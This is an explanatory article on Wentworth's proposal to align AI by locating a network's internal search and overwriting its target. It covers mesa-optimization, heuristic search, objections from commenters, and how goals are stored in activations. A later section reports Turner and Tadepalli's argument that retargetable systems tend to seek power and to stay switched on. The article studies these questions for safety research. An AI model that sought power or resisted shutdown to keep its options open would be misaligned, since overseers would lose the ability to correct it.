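# Retargeting a neural network's internal search, and the problem of goals stored in superposition

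## The proposal to find a network's search and change its target

Retargeting the search is a proposal for aligning an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) system, or making it pursue what its designers intend, by editing its internals. Researchers would find the part of the system that plans, identify the target it plans towards, and replace that target with a better one. The alignment researcher John Wentworth described the idea in August 2022 in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, a short post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for technical work on AI safety.

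A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. Its weights are the fixed numbers it multiplies and adds with. Training sets them by repeatedly and slightly adjusting each one in the direction that improves the network's score on its task. The network's activations are the numbers the weights produce from a particular input, such as a picture of a maze or a line of text, so they change with the input. Nobody writes down what any of these numbers mean, and interpretability is the field that tries to work it out afterwards.

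The activations of a layer with n units can be treated as a point *a* in a space of n dimensions. A common working assumption in interpretability is that a feature, meaning a property that the network represents, corresponds to a direction *v* in this space, and that the further *a* lies along *v*, the more of the property there is. To edit a feature, researchers replace *a* with *a* + *cv*, where a positive *c* strengthens the feature and a negative *c* weakens it. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), researchers find the direction for a concept like honesty by presenting a model with material that evokes the concept, recording the activations and looking for a direction that tracks it. Adding or subtracting that direction changes how the model behaves. Directions need not be perpendicular, so a network can represent more features than it has dimensions,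 which researchers call superposition.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) names two problems that can lead a trained network to pursue something its designers did not want. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a score for training to raise that matches the designers' intention. Even with such a score, the network may learn a different target that merely correlated with a high score during training. Inner alignment is the problem of making the learned target match the score.

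Their example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. It scores 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. On those mazes, an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same score, so the score gives no reason to prefer either. The two behave differently in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. There, the red-seeking agent still navigates well, but towards the wrong thing. If that is what has gone wrong, retraining the navigation seems wasteful, and Wentworth proposes leaving it alone and changing the target.

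### Two assumptions and three steps

Wentworth's plan first requires that the network have an internal concept matching a target its designers would accept. His candidates include human values, what the user intends, imitation of a human, and corrigibility, roughly a system's readiness to accept correction. He expects such concepts to exist because he accepts some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, according to which many different minds that learn from the same environment arrive at much the same concepts. His standard example, repeated in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), is a box of gas. Collisions between molecules amplify any uncertainty about their velocities until only a few quantities, such as the total energy, the number of particles and the volume of the box, still help to predict anything. A human, a machine and an alien would all have to describe the gas by those quantities.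 It is much less clear that they would also converge on a concept like "what the user intends". In 2022 Wentworth guessed that user intention and human mimicry would be easier to express in a network's terms than human values, and he left the question to experiment.

He also assumes that the network contains a general-purpose search process, meaning one that takes in any goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves it or scores well on it. The simplest kind of search generates candidate plans, evaluates them against a target and selects one, but Wentworth does not expect an efficient search to go through whole plans. It can split a problem into smaller ones, or use a constraint such as a full calendar to rule out many plans at once. He relies on Hubinger and colleagues for the assumption that training will produce a search. They count a system as an optimizer if it searches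 internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system", and they call a trained model that fits this description a mesa-optimizer. The description concerns internal structure, so good behaviour is no evidence that a system fits it. For example, a bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle without doing any search, because its designer did the search beforehand.

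Why should training produce a search? Hubinger and colleagues give an argument from variety, which they put in the form of a small model. Suppose that an environment comes in N versions, each of which needs its own policy, and measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining possibilities. Training supplies P bits. Some of them, f(x), go into producing a network that itself does x bits of searching when it runs. The rest go into tuning ready-made responses, spread evenly over all N versions. The optimization that reaches any one version is then

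(P − f(x))/N + x.

If each further bit of run-time search takes more training to produce than the last, this total is greatest where f′(x) = N. Another bit of search is worth having as long as it takes fewer than N bits of training to produce. This condition is hard to meet with a single maze but very easy to meet with a million different ones.

Their other argument is that training tends to favour simple solutions, and a method for solving any maze has a shorter description than the list of turns through one very long maze. So a network might learn to search even if it was trained only on that maze.

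Hubinger and colleagues presented this as theory, mainly about systems more advanced than those of 2019, and they called the model a toy with questionable simplifications. They also described pressures against a network learning to search. When training uses far more computation than running the network does, most of the optimization may go into tuning many rules of thumb. A penalty on running time also favors rules of thumb. Finally, training proceeds by small improvements, and it may have trouble reaching a search algorithm this way because a partial one may be useless.

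Even if the argument succeeds, it proves less than Wentworth needs. A network that searches for routes to doors is a mesa-optimizer by this definition, but if every step of its search assumes that the target is a door, the search can't be given another. Wentworth's stronger claim, that the search would be general enough to accept a new target, drew objections as soon as he made it.

Given both assumptions, the plan has three steps. Researchers identify the network's concept for their chosen alignment target, identify the search process, and then rewire the search or set its input so that the concept becomes its target. In the comments under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth narrowed the last step. An efficient search calls itself on smaller problems (to reach the airport, first reach the station), and those inner calls need their own targets. He would change only the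 outermost call's target and let the search set whatever subgoals the new target requires.

### The route-finder and its memory cell

A route-finding program might have a map of numbered junctions and the roads between them, a procedure for finding the shortest route, and a memory cell that holds the destination's number. The procedure extends routes outward from the current position, compares the junctions they reach with the number in the cell, and returns the shortest route that matches. If the cell holds 212, the number for the railway station, the program returns routes to the station. To make it return routes to the hospital instead, someone finds the hospital's number on the program's own map, 587, traces the procedure to the cell it reads, and writes 587 there. The program then finds routes to the hospital, using the same map and procedure as before.

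This is retargeting in the strict sense, because the existing search gets a new target and keeps its competence. Writing the word "hospital" into the cell would achieve nothing, since the procedure compares junction numbers. Likewise, Wentworth expects the first step of his plan to be more like composing the intended target in the network's internal language than selecting a ready-made concept.

But the route-finder has a destination cell because a programmer put the destination where it would be easy to find. Training keeps whatever arrangement of weights scores well, and an arrangement with the destination in one cell need not score any better than one with a dozen copies of it, or one that spreads it across thousands of weights that also do other work. A trained network may therefore have no such cell. Hubinger and colleagues' definition does not settle whether it does, since an objective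 can be explicit without being in one place. A network could satisfy both of Wentworth's assumptions, with a good concept of the hospital and a good search, and still have no single thing to overwrite.

### What Wentworth claims and what he concedes

Wentworth's main claim is that his method "completely and totally eliminates the inner alignment problem", because the designers set the network's target directly. He adds that the method is simple enough that its failures are mostly obvious. He contrasts it with schemes that, in his view, only move the hard part of alignment from one black box to another.

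If all three steps succeed, the claim about inner alignment is true almost by definition. The training score and the network's own target may still differ as much as ever, but the difference stops mattering once nobody relies on the score to instil the target. However, researchers also need to know that the steps have succeeded. If they mistake the concept of red things for the concept of doors and connect the search to the wrong one, they will build by hand the same agent that bad luck in training produced in the maze example. Wentworth's argument starts by supposing that "we had great interpretability tools", which leaves a good part of the inner alignment problem unsolved.

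He concedes that the proposal has considerable limitations. It does not solve outer alignment, since someone still has to choose a target that is good to pursue. He does not think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target would mean "game over", and he would want a method that fails gracefully. The system would also have to cope with changes in its own picture of the world, or the concept that the target relies on might no longer be coherent. Researchers could not wait until the end of training to make the edit, because the system might already be capable and misaligned by then. They would probably have to repeat the edit during training, while the search was still only partly formed.

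Wentworth acknowledges that either assumption may also be false. He replies that without natural abstractions, interpretability as a whole might fail, which would damage rival schemes too. He adds that a system without a retargetable search might not be very dangerous. This second reply holds only if dangerous intelligence requires such a search, a further assumption that Wentworth marks with an "if".

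Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, answered the first reply in the comments by arguing that rival schemes depend on interpretability to different degrees. In debate, where AI systems argue against each other before a judge, even a crude tool has some use. A debater who can show only that certain neurons are active can still point out that its opponent is thinking about making pathogens. Retargeting can't use a tool that crude, because it needs to locate and rewrite a target. Shah allowed that one might doubt whether the partial help in debate reduces the risk of catastrophe at all, but he seems right that debate can use cruder tools than retargeting can.

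### Retargeting in Wentworth's later plans

In 2022, Wentworth called the method a baseline, a starting point for thinking about the problems it leaves unsolved. It has nonetheless stayed in the research plan he revises at the end of each year. In *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), he presents it as one example of a broader family of strategies that read and write a network's internal language directly, and remarks that the method's rather strong assumptions could probably be relaxed. By then he had also stopped treating human values as the primary target. He thought the choice should depend on which targets a network can express, which he considered an empirical question.

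*The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) proposes first clearing up the confusions about agency and abstraction until interpretability works and generalizes, then looking through the AI's concepts for a good target and retargeting the search. The same post explains why nobody should attempt this with existing tools. Wentworth imagines doing it with ROME, a technique that edits what a language model represents through a small adjustment to its weights, and judges that ROME and its variants do not work robustly enough. The components they pick out are polysemantic, meaning that each helps represent several unrelated things. He blames researchers for treating neurons, directions in activation space and simple components of weight matrices as the natural units of representation because they are easy to measure, without first finding out what the natural units are.

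Wentworth's own attempt to do better did not work very well. *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024) describes the three to four months that he and his colleague David Lorell spent on an image editor meant to change things like the position of one person's head by editing concepts inside an image-generating network. Wentworth regards the project as a major mistake, chiefly because they learned so little from its failure. The project tested editing a network's concepts and involved no search that could be redirected. In the same update, he put the probability of a good outcome from AI below 50%, having largely given up hope that the field would soon settle on a shared approach.

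At the end of December 2025, the plan still ended with finding a good target among the AI's concepts and retargeting the search. Wentworth describes this as a median plan among many possible ones, and he works mostly on natural abstraction because he thinks the same problem blocks most of the others. In a comment on *The Plan − 2025 Update*, a reader objected that concepts such as love and humour may depend on the kind of mind that has them, so an AI with a different architecture might have no natural version of them. Designers would then have to aim the AI at some indirect description of what people value, and the reader found it hard to imagine how anyone would point a search at that, even if the AI had a search to retarget.

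The progress Wentworth has reported since 2022 is mostly about concepts. The 2023 version of his plan includes retargeting only if general-purpose search turns out to be "convergent", meaning that training produces it in many different networks. If it isn't, he expects the same research to still yield much better interpretability, but there would be no search to retarget in the plan's last step.

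## Whether the search would work with a different target

The route-finder in the previous section is easy to retarget because it uses the destination's number only to check whether a route has arrived. It extends routes in every direction, including away from the hospital, which would be far too slow on a map of a whole country. Faster programs estimate how far each junction is from the destination and extend the most promising routes first. This estimate, called a heuristic, makes retargeting harder. If a programmer built the heuristic for the station, the program will still explore towards the station even after someone writes the hospital's number into the memory cell.

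### How a heuristic guides A*

The standard example of heuristic search is A* (pronounced "A star"), which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael of the Stanford Research Institute published in 1968. It came out of their work on Shakey, a mobile robot that could plan its own actions. A* keeps a list of places it has reached but not yet explored from. At each step it takes from the list the place n with the lowest value of

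f(n) = g(n) + h(n, t),

where g(n) is the cost of the cheapest route found so far from the start to n, and h(n, t) is the estimated cost of getting from n to the target t. It then adds n's neighbours to the list, and it stops when the place it takes is the target. Textbooks usually write h(n) and leave out the t, since the target stays the same throughout a search. Retargeting changes it, so the t matters.

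If h never overestimates the remaining cost, it is called admissible, and A* always returns a cheapest route. An admissible heuristic can still be nearly useless, for example if it gives 0 everywhere. The closer its estimates are to the true cost, the less A* has to examine. Lecture slides from the University of Washington give figures for the 8-puzzle, in which the player slides eight numbered tiles around a 3×3 frame until they are in order. When the solution was 12 moves away, a search with no heuristic went through 3,644,035 positions on average, counting repeats. A* went through 227 when its heuristic was the number of misplaced tiles, and 73 when it added up how far each tile was from its proper square. At 24 moves, A* went through 39,135 and 1,641 positions with these two heuristics, and searching without one was no longer practical. So a search that loses its heuristic may still be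 correct in principle but take too long to be useful.

An empty 5×5 grid is enough to show what happens when the target moves. Label the squares (x, y), with x and y running from 0 to 4, and let each move go one square up, down, left or right at a cost of 1. The target is at (4,4). The Manhattan distance,

h(n, t) = |x(n) − x(t)| + |y(n) − y(t)|,

counts the moves between a square and the target, and with no walls it is exactly right. Suppose that one program works out this formula whenever it needs an estimate, while another has memorised the 25 values for the target (4,4) in a table. The two programs behave identically for as long as the target stays where it is.

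Now move the target to (0,4). The formula takes t as an argument, so it adapts at once. At (0,3), right beside the new target, it gives |0 − 0| + |3 − 4| = 1. The table still gives 5 there, the distance to the old target. It gives 0 at (4,4), which is now four moves from where the program should be going. If both programs start at (2,4), halfway between the old target and the new one, they rank their first moves along the top row in opposite orders:

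| First move | g | h from the formula | f with the formula | h from the old table | f with the old table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, to (1,4) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Right, to (3,4) | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

With the formula, A* goes left and examines three squares, counting the start and the target. With the table, it goes right to (3,4) and (4,4) before working its way back, and the target is between the eighth and the twelfth square it examines, depending on how it breaks ties. It eventually reaches the new target because the check for arrival uses that target. In a problem too big to search exhaustively, the program would probably run out of time near the old target. The search is also no longer guaranteed to find a shortest route, because the table now overestimates some distances.

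A* uses the target both to check for arrival and to compute the heuristic. An edit that changes only the check gives the search a new target but makes it worse at searching, so the edit is not retargeting in the strict sense. Nobody could tell from the programs' behaviour before the target changed which of them would still work afterwards.

### Generating heuristics by relaxing a problem

Wentworth answers that a general search can produce its own heuristics. He argued this at length later in August 2022, in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (Wentworth, 2022), after finding that readers of his proposal understood "search" very differently. He describes a method called problem relaxation, in which the search ignores most of a problem's constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses that solution to guide its work on the full problem. In a maze,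 for example, it can ignore the walls. The shortest path is then a straight line to the exit, and the length of that line serves as the heuristic.

If moves can go in only four directions, ignoring the walls gives the Manhattan distance instead. This estimate is never too high, because removing the walls leaves every existing route open, so the shortest route can't get longer. The same reasoning applies to any relaxed problem, and the heuristics for the 8-puzzle also come from relaxed problems. If a tile could jump straight to its proper square, the number of misplaced tiles would be the exact number of moves needed. If tiles could slide over one another, the exact number would be the sum of their distances from their proper squares.

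This matters for retargeting because the target is part of the problem that gets relaxed. If the target changes, the procedure generates a new heuristic to match, so nobody has to find and edit the old one. A network that had learned to relax problems might need only one edit, to the target.

Leon Lang, commenting on the post, doubted that "relax the problem" was a clear instruction, because choosing which constraints to ignore seems to require a prior sense of how the problem divides up. In the maze, someone could just as well ignore the rule that each move covers one square. Every square would then be a single jump from the exit, and the heuristic would be useless. Wentworth calls relaxation an existence proof, and it does prove that general methods for generating heuristics exist, but it doesn't show whether training finds them.

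Wentworth also argues that many heuristics depend much more on the environment than on the target, so they would still work if the target changed. For example, someone with a crowded calendar benefits from choosing a time slot first, whether they are planning a shopping trip, a meeting or a holiday. He expects such heuristics to be common because the same few constraints, such as time, money and the laws of physics, limit most plans in a given environment. A search can also store solutions to recurring subproblems, and many of those will be useful for the new target too.

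Some learned heuristics are clearly much more like the memorised table than the formula. For example, many AI agents learn a value function, which estimates how much of the reward they were trained on will follow from each state. The more a network's competence comes from estimates like these, the less of it would survive retargeting.

### Shah's objections and what he conceded

Rohin Shah argued in the comments under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* that the AI systems people should worry about would probably not contain a retargetable search. He saw retargetable search as a very specific claim about how intelligence works, gave it a low prior probability, and found the arguments for it relatively weak. He also thought that training would select strongly for efficiency, and that search is inefficient compared with heuristics. A model that can perform 10^15 operations cannot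 compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten plans, or even a million, but most of the work would be in coming up with those plans.

Suppose a route-finder has learned to propose ten good routes to the station, and a final step picks the best one. Someone then changes the final step's target to the hospital. The edit works as intended, but the program returns a useless route, because it can only pick whichever of the ten station routes ends nearest to the hospital.

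Wentworth was puzzled by the contrast between search and heuristics, since A* uses both, and suspected that Shah was thinking of brute force. Shah replied that he had meant to include A*, and that it was a poor candidate for retargeting because both the target and the heuristic would have to change. He thought that A* heuristics were already very specific to a setting and a goal, and more powerful systems would need even more specialised ones. A solution to outer alignment would supply the right target but not a heuristic for reaching it. In response, Wentworth pointed to relaxation and to heuristics tied to the environment rather than the goal, both of which he developed in the follow-up post.

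Shah then asked what kind of system Wentworth had in mind, and described two. One has A* as a subroutine. The rest of the system formulates useful subgoals, turns each into a search problem with its own heuristic, runs the subroutine and acts on the result. The other is itself an A* search, with a learned model of the world, a way to predict the effects of actions, and a single fixed goal. Because the goal of the second system never changes, Shah saw no reason for training to produce general heuristics instead of ones that work only for that goal. In the first system, most of the alignment work seemed to him to lie in the part that formulates the problems, since changing the subroutine's target would achieve little if the rest of the system then set a new one.

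Wentworth said he meant roughly the system with a subroutine, except that the search itself would do much of the work of setting subgoals and generating heuristics. This surprised Shah, who had assumed they were discussing a system that is one search, because he could not see what the objective of a mesa-optimizer would be otherwise. If some part of the AI was choosing targets for the search as it went along, he asked, did Wentworth want to replace that part with a fixed concept such as human values? He also asked why, if this would not cripple the AI, training had not already done the same thing with a fixed concept of reward.

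It was in reply to this that Wentworth limited the edit to the "outermost call" and left the search to set its own subgoals.

This partly persuaded Shah. He agreed that a trained network could plausibly have this architecture, and he saw no very strong reason for retargeting to fail on it. He also agreed that his argument from inefficiency did not clearly apply to it, and said that the recursion was the main thing he had not been considering. But he still expected real systems to be tuned much more closely to the domains they were trained on, with search in a minor role. He also expected more problems to appear once someone worked out the details of the proposed architecture, since it was unclear to him where it would keep its concepts. That is partly a question about how a network stores a target, which the next section covers.

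Wentworth's reply does not fully answer Shah's question about reward. Training may well have fixed the target of the outermost call, and the proposal needs a target to overwrite. But if that target never changed during training, the heuristics that serve the outermost call have only had to work for that one target. The inner calls do have to handle many targets, but these are all subgoals of the same overall one. A planner trained only to reach the airport will have practised reaching stations, bus stops and taxi ranks. It could probably cope with a hospital, which is another place on the same map. "What the user intends" is much less like the targets it has practised on, and recursion alone gives little reason to think that the planner could handle it.

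### Whether training favours a search that accepts new targets

Wentworth also uses recursion to argue that training would produce a retargetable search. One way to find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle is to look for routes to places in between, such as San Francisco or Sacramento. A procedure that accepts any two endpoints can solve both these smaller problems and the large one. A search with Seattle built into it would need extra machinery for each smaller problem.

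He combines this with Hubinger and colleagues' argument from simplicity, which he puts in terms of compactness. A solution that needs fewer weights leaves more of the others free to vary, so more settings of the weights implement it and training is more likely to find it. On the 5×5 grid, memorised tables for every possible target would take 25 × 25 = 625 numbers, and one short formula replaces them all. If the target was always (4,4), however, the shortest rule is h = 8 − x − y, which gives the right answer at every square but has no place to put a new target. Compactness still favours a formula over a table, but it doesn't favour one that accepts new targets unless something during training requires different ones. The argument therefore depends heavily on recursion, or on training with many different goals.

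Thane Ruthenis added in the comments that agents in the real world often face situations for which they could not have memorised a response, and that if failure is fatal, selection favours generality directly. Wentworth agreed that he had left this out.

Ivan Vendrov had recently argued in a post that training does not select for inner search. The argument from relaxation moved him substantially towards expecting algorithms like A*. He still thought that the argument from recursion worked only for recurrent networks, which run the same weights repeatedly on their own earlier activations, and not for transformers, the architecture of most language models. This restriction matters less now that many language models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, since everything they write becomes input to the next step. But a search carried out partly in written text is not quite the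 internal search that Wentworth proposed to edit. Some of the best evidence that networks can learn to plan comes from the recurrent network trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

Vendrov rejected the argument from compactness because he thought training favours solutions with small weights, which need not have short descriptions. If the solutions were so compact, he argued, researchers should have been able to compress GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, to a tenth or a hundredth of its size, but its performance fell dramatically after compression by a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, replied that preferring small weights and preferring short descriptions might be roughly equivalent, and that a solution that leaves half the weights free is already very broad. They did not settle the matter. Much smaller models have since outperformed GPT-3, which weakens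 the evidence from compression, although better training explains much of their improvement.

It is also unclear what counts as a search. Oliver Sourbut objected that Wentworth's definition, which mentions only the goal that goes in and the plan that comes out, seems to include inverting a matrix to find the line that best fits some data, which computes the answer directly, without comparing alternatives. *Searching for Search* (2022) is more pessimistic. It starts from the definition of a mesa-optimizer as a system that searches, and concludes that "we don't even know what 'search' is" once we look beyond familiar examples. The breadth of Wentworth's definition matters little for retargeting itself, because a calculation that accepts a new goal is retargetable whether or not it compares candidates. But it makes the search harder to find, because researchers who look for a list of plans and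 a step that scores them could miss a calculation that has neither.

### Whether a human's search could be retargeted

Shah asked whether it would be easy to retarget an adult human's search, given a full understanding of the person's brain and the ability to edit it. He expected it would not be. Wentworth said it basically would be, although the result would be quite different from a human.

Wentworth's evidence was the job of an acquaintance he calls Benito. Over a couple of years, Benito had to build a prototype of an office, find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, ship books internationally by Christmas and decide which of several hundred applicants to hire for a trial. He did most of these things only once, so he can't have had specialised heuristics for each, yet he did a decent job. Wentworth concluded that humans contain a retargetable search and that other people retarget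 it all the time. He added that most people rarely use it. They rely on stored responses, and when pressed they are unsure what target to give the search. Someone whose search was fixed on one target would pursue it single-mindedly, so Wentworth expected the result to seem very unlike a person.

Benito's job is good evidence that human planning can work toward many kinds of goal, but weaker evidence about the edit Wentworth has in mind. Benito presumably found housing for 13 people because he wanted to do his job well, or to keep it, so in Wentworth's terms the housing was the target of an inner call. To retarget the outermost call, someone would have to change what Benito wanted from the job. The example also doesn't resolve Shah's doubt. He expects search to play only a small part in what people do, and Wentworth agrees that most people hardly use it.

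### Stockfish and the problem of competitiveness

Another commenter under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* argued that the best algorithms for a task can't be generally retargetable, citing Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Its search through possible moves could serve other goals, but its speed comes from very specialised heuristics for judging which moves are likely to win. If someone retargeted Stockfish to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has, neither those heuristics nor its endgame tables, which store the outcomes of positions with few pieces left, would help.

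The new goal is trivial if taken literally, because a player starts with eight pawns and can never gain another, but finishing the game with as many pawns as possible makes the same point. A page from the University of Vermont reproduces part of Stockfish's hand-written code for evaluating middlegame positions. The code adds up terms for the value of the pieces, their squares, the pawns and the freedom to move, and subtracts the opponent's total for each term. A program that used this score to try to keep its pawns would give up several of them to save its queen, when it should give up the queen to save the pawns. It would also promote a pawn to a queen, and so lose a pawn. Newer versions of Stockfish judge positions with a trained neural network, which would have to learn the new goal from new examples.

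The commenter drew the same conclusion about human values. An AI might have a good concept of them and still lack a good way to estimate how an action would affect them in the long run. Finding heuristics as good as the old ones would probably take a separate learning process, and equally good ones may not exist. The commenter expected heuristics to multiply the speed of a search, so losing them would slow it greatly. The commenter compared the difference to sorting a list with a proper algorithm instead of shuffling it at random until it is in order.

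The replies argued that Stockfish only plays chess, whereas the systems that worry Wentworth could handle a very wide range of tasks. One reply held that such systems must be near the general end of the spectrum, because otherwise they could not generalise as they do. Another accepted that most trained systems would be specialised, but thought that most of the catastrophic risk would come from the general ones.

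The commenter answered that being general does not mean being equally good at everything. Humans are general, but they are much better at climbing mountains than at playing Go, and much better at seeking status than at building large cubes of iron. A general AI would build specialised tools, as humans do, and a retargeted AI might find it much easier to build tools for goals it can measure than for human values. It would then compete with AIs that had not been retargeted, whose heuristics still fitted their goals. The defender of generality thought the retargeted systems would be inefficient but good enough, because there would not be much competition and people with such good interpretability tools could probably retarget every AI that mattered. The commenter thought even moderate competition would be a serious problem, and compared the gap to the one between modern neural networks and support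 vector machines, an older and much weaker method.

The objection seems right about Stockfish, and the replies seem right that Stockfish is unusually specialised, but neither point shows how much of a general AI's competence would depend on its old target. Relying on there being few competitors would also be politically difficult, since someone would have to persuade or compel every developer of a capable system to accept a less capable one.

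Another commenter suggested using the same tools without changing the target of a finished search. If researchers could detect the search and read its target, they could stop a training run that had learned the wrong target, change the training and start again. They might not have to complete each run, because the search could settle on its target early. In a run that learned the right target, the heuristics would develop alongside it, so nobody would have to transfer them from the wrong one. This method gives up the direct control over the target that Wentworth claimed and relies on training to produce the right one eventually, but researchers could at least tell when training had failed.

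## Where a target can be stored and what would replace it

Even if a network contains a search that would work with other targets, someone still has to change its current target. Wentworth would do this by rewiring the search or setting its input. Neither method requires the target to be stored in one place, though a single location would make the edit easier to find.

### What an edit has to achieve

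Let T be the set of targets that designers might want a network to pursue. Retargeting is possible in principle if, for every target t in T, some edit makes the network pursue t competently while keeping its existing knowledge. Being able to switch the network only between the station and the bus stop is not enough if designers want it to pursue "what the user intends". An edit also fails the condition if it directs the route-finder towards the hospital but makes it get lost, or if it deletes half its map.

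The condition as stated is too easy to meet. Someone could train a second network from scratch to pursue t and copy its weights over the first network's, which would count as an edit but save no work. The proposal is useful only if researchers can work out the edit by understanding the network, and the target's location affects how hard that is.

Storing the target in one place is enough if every part of the search reads it from there, including whatever generates the heuristics. This is true of the route-finder with the distance formula, but not of the one with the memorised table, because the table's values do not depend on the cell.

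The target doesn't have to be stored in one place, though. A route-finder could add up the numbers in a thousand cells and use the total, 212, as its destination. Probably no single cell contains 212, but adding 375 to any one of them changes the destination to 587, the hospital. Another program could store 212 in each of twelve cells and use whichever number most of them contain. Here 212 is easy to find, but changing the destination requires overwriting seven cells. Both programs meet the condition, and finding the target in a cell is a poor guide to whether changing that cell is enough to change the destination.

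Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, also define retargetability without reference to storage. They treat a decision-maker as a function f of a parameter θ, where f(A | θ) measures how strongly it favours a set of outcomes A. It is retargetable from A to another set B if one fixed rearrangement φ turns every θ that favours A into one that favours B:

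f(A | θ) > f(B | θ) implies f(B | φ·θ) > f(A | φ·θ).

In the main example, the video-game character Pac-Man can turn towards a ghost and die, or turn the other way and reach one of two fruits. If θ assigns 10 to dying, 5 to one fruit and 0 to the other, he dies. Swapping the 10 and the 5 makes him go for the first fruit. A decision-maker that always chooses death is not retargetable, but one that chooses at random is trivially retargetable, because no θ makes it favour death over the two fruits together. The definition therefore requires no competence, and retargeting in Wentworth's sense requires more than meeting this definition.

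Turner and Tadepalli use the definition to argue that retargetable systems tend to seek power. For every assignment of values that makes death the best outcome for Pac-Man, two rearrangements make survival best, since survival leaves more outcomes open. This is a concern for the proposal because, if an AI's target is easy to change, most of the wrong targets it might end up with would give it a reason to stay switched on and keep its options open. But the result comes from counting rearrangements of θ, and designers would not pick a target at random.

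Testing whether an edit has changed a target also takes some care. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model, as it moved through grids with obstacles. The study copied activations between runs that differed in the position of either the goal or the agent, to see whether the model's next move changed. It sensibly used only pairs of runs with no optimal move in common, because if "right" were optimal in both, a successful edit would look like a failure. The model also had to have chosen an optimal move in both runs before the edit, so that incompetence could not explain the results. Such a test can show that the activations affect the next move, but showing that the network would competently pursue the new goal would require letting it finish the route.

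### Neurons and directions

A target can be localizable even if no single neuron stores it. Suppose a layer of four neurons has activations *a* = (3, 1, 2, 0), and the search reads its target along the direction *v* = (½, ½, ½, ½). The reading is the dot product *v·a*, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, giving (3 + 1 + 2 + 0)/2 = 3. Adding 2*v* moves the activations along this direction alone, to (4, 2, 3, 1), which changes every neuron and raises the reading to 5.

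Suppose another part of the network reads the colour of the nearest door along *u* = (½, −½, ½, −½). That reading was 2 before the edit and is still 2 afterwards, because *u* is perpendicular to *v*. Editing only the first neuron would require adding 4 to it, giving (7, 1, 2, 0). The target reading would again be 5, but the door reading would rise from 2 to 4, so editing one neuron does more damage than editing all four.

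If *v* has length 1, researchers can set the reading to a chosen value *r* by replacing *a* with *a* + (*r* − *v·a*)*v*. Some targets need several directions. For example, a position on a map has two coordinates, so a network might represent it in a plane. More generally, a network might represent a target in a subspace, which contains every point that a few directions can reach in combination. If the directions are not perpendicular, as in superposition, changing one reading also changes others. Wentworth doubts that directions are the natural units of representation, so a direction that controls the target in tests may be only part of what the network uses.

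### A target in the activations

The easiest target to edit is probably one that the network writes out as a list of numbers and passes to its policy, the part that chooses actions. Engineers sometimes build agents this way. In *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026), an encoder φ turns the current state S and a goal G into a code Z = φ(S, G). The policy receives S and Z but not G. Training adjusts the encoder and the policy together so that the policy predicts recorded actions. After training, a higher-level policy replaces the encoder and supplies codes for subgoals.

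To retarget this policy, someone would overwrite Z. The policy already works with codes that don't come from its original encoder, so it should also work with one that a person supplies, as long as the code is in the format it learned. However, Z depends on the state as well as the goal. The code for the hospital may be different at the airport and at the station, so a researcher who recorded it once and pasted it in at every step could send the agent to the wrong place. Also, Z encodes a subgoal, so overwriting it changes what Wentworth would call an inner call, and the higher-level policy would keep supplying subgoals for the old target.

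Activations last only as long as the calculation that uses them, so someone would have to repeat the edit on each input or change the weights that produce Z. Changing the target is easier when it is part of the input. A user who asks a language model for directions to the station can change the target by asking for something else, but the inner alignment problem concerns targets that nobody supplied.

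### A pointer to a concept in the world model

A search might also refer to a concept that the network stores elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues describe a mesa-optimizer whose objective "points to" information in its model of the world. A route-finder would do this if its cell referred to the map's entry for "nearest hospital" instead of containing 587. If a nearer hospital opened and someone updated the map, the program would drive there, whereas a program with 587 in its cell would still drive to the old one.

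Hubinger and colleagues contrast pointers with objectives that training builds in completely. A built-in objective has to be right from the start, since a system that pursues it has no incentive to change it when it learns something new. A pointer can be much shorter, because the system fills in the details from its surroundings. But a pointer needs something to point to, and early humans could not have inferred from anything they saw that DNA existed. Evolution therefore could not point their motives at spreading their genes, and they came to care directly about things like food and community. Retargeting by pointer has the same restriction, because the network must learn a concept before anyone can aim the search at it. This makes Wentworth's advice to start retargeting early in training harder to follow.

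Changing a pointer is different from changing the concept it points to. Suppose the cell refers to the map's entry for the station, and someone wants the program to drive to the hospital. They could make the cell refer to the hospital's entry, or they could leave the cell alone and move the station on the map to where the hospital is. Either program will drive to the hospital, so you could not distinguish them by checking only their destinations. But the program with the altered map will also take people to the hospital when they want to catch a train, and if someone corrects the map, it will go back to driving to the station.

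*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) describes a successful edit to content. It studies an agent trained by reinforcement learning (RL), which means learning from rewards, to reach whatever goal state it is given. The agent represents each state s as a list of numbers ψ(s) and tends to move towards states whose numbers resemble those of the goal g. The edit set ψ(s) = −ψ(g) for every state in one room of a four-room environment. The agent then avoided that room and found other paths to the goal. This is a neat way to keep the agent out of a room, but it works by falsely representing the room as the exact opposite of the goal.

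The same agent's representation also contained errors. When it started closer to the goal, it headed for the nearest region that resembled the goal in its representation, even when a shorter path led to the real one. So an agent can have the right goal and still go to the wrong place, because it represents that place as too similar to the goal.

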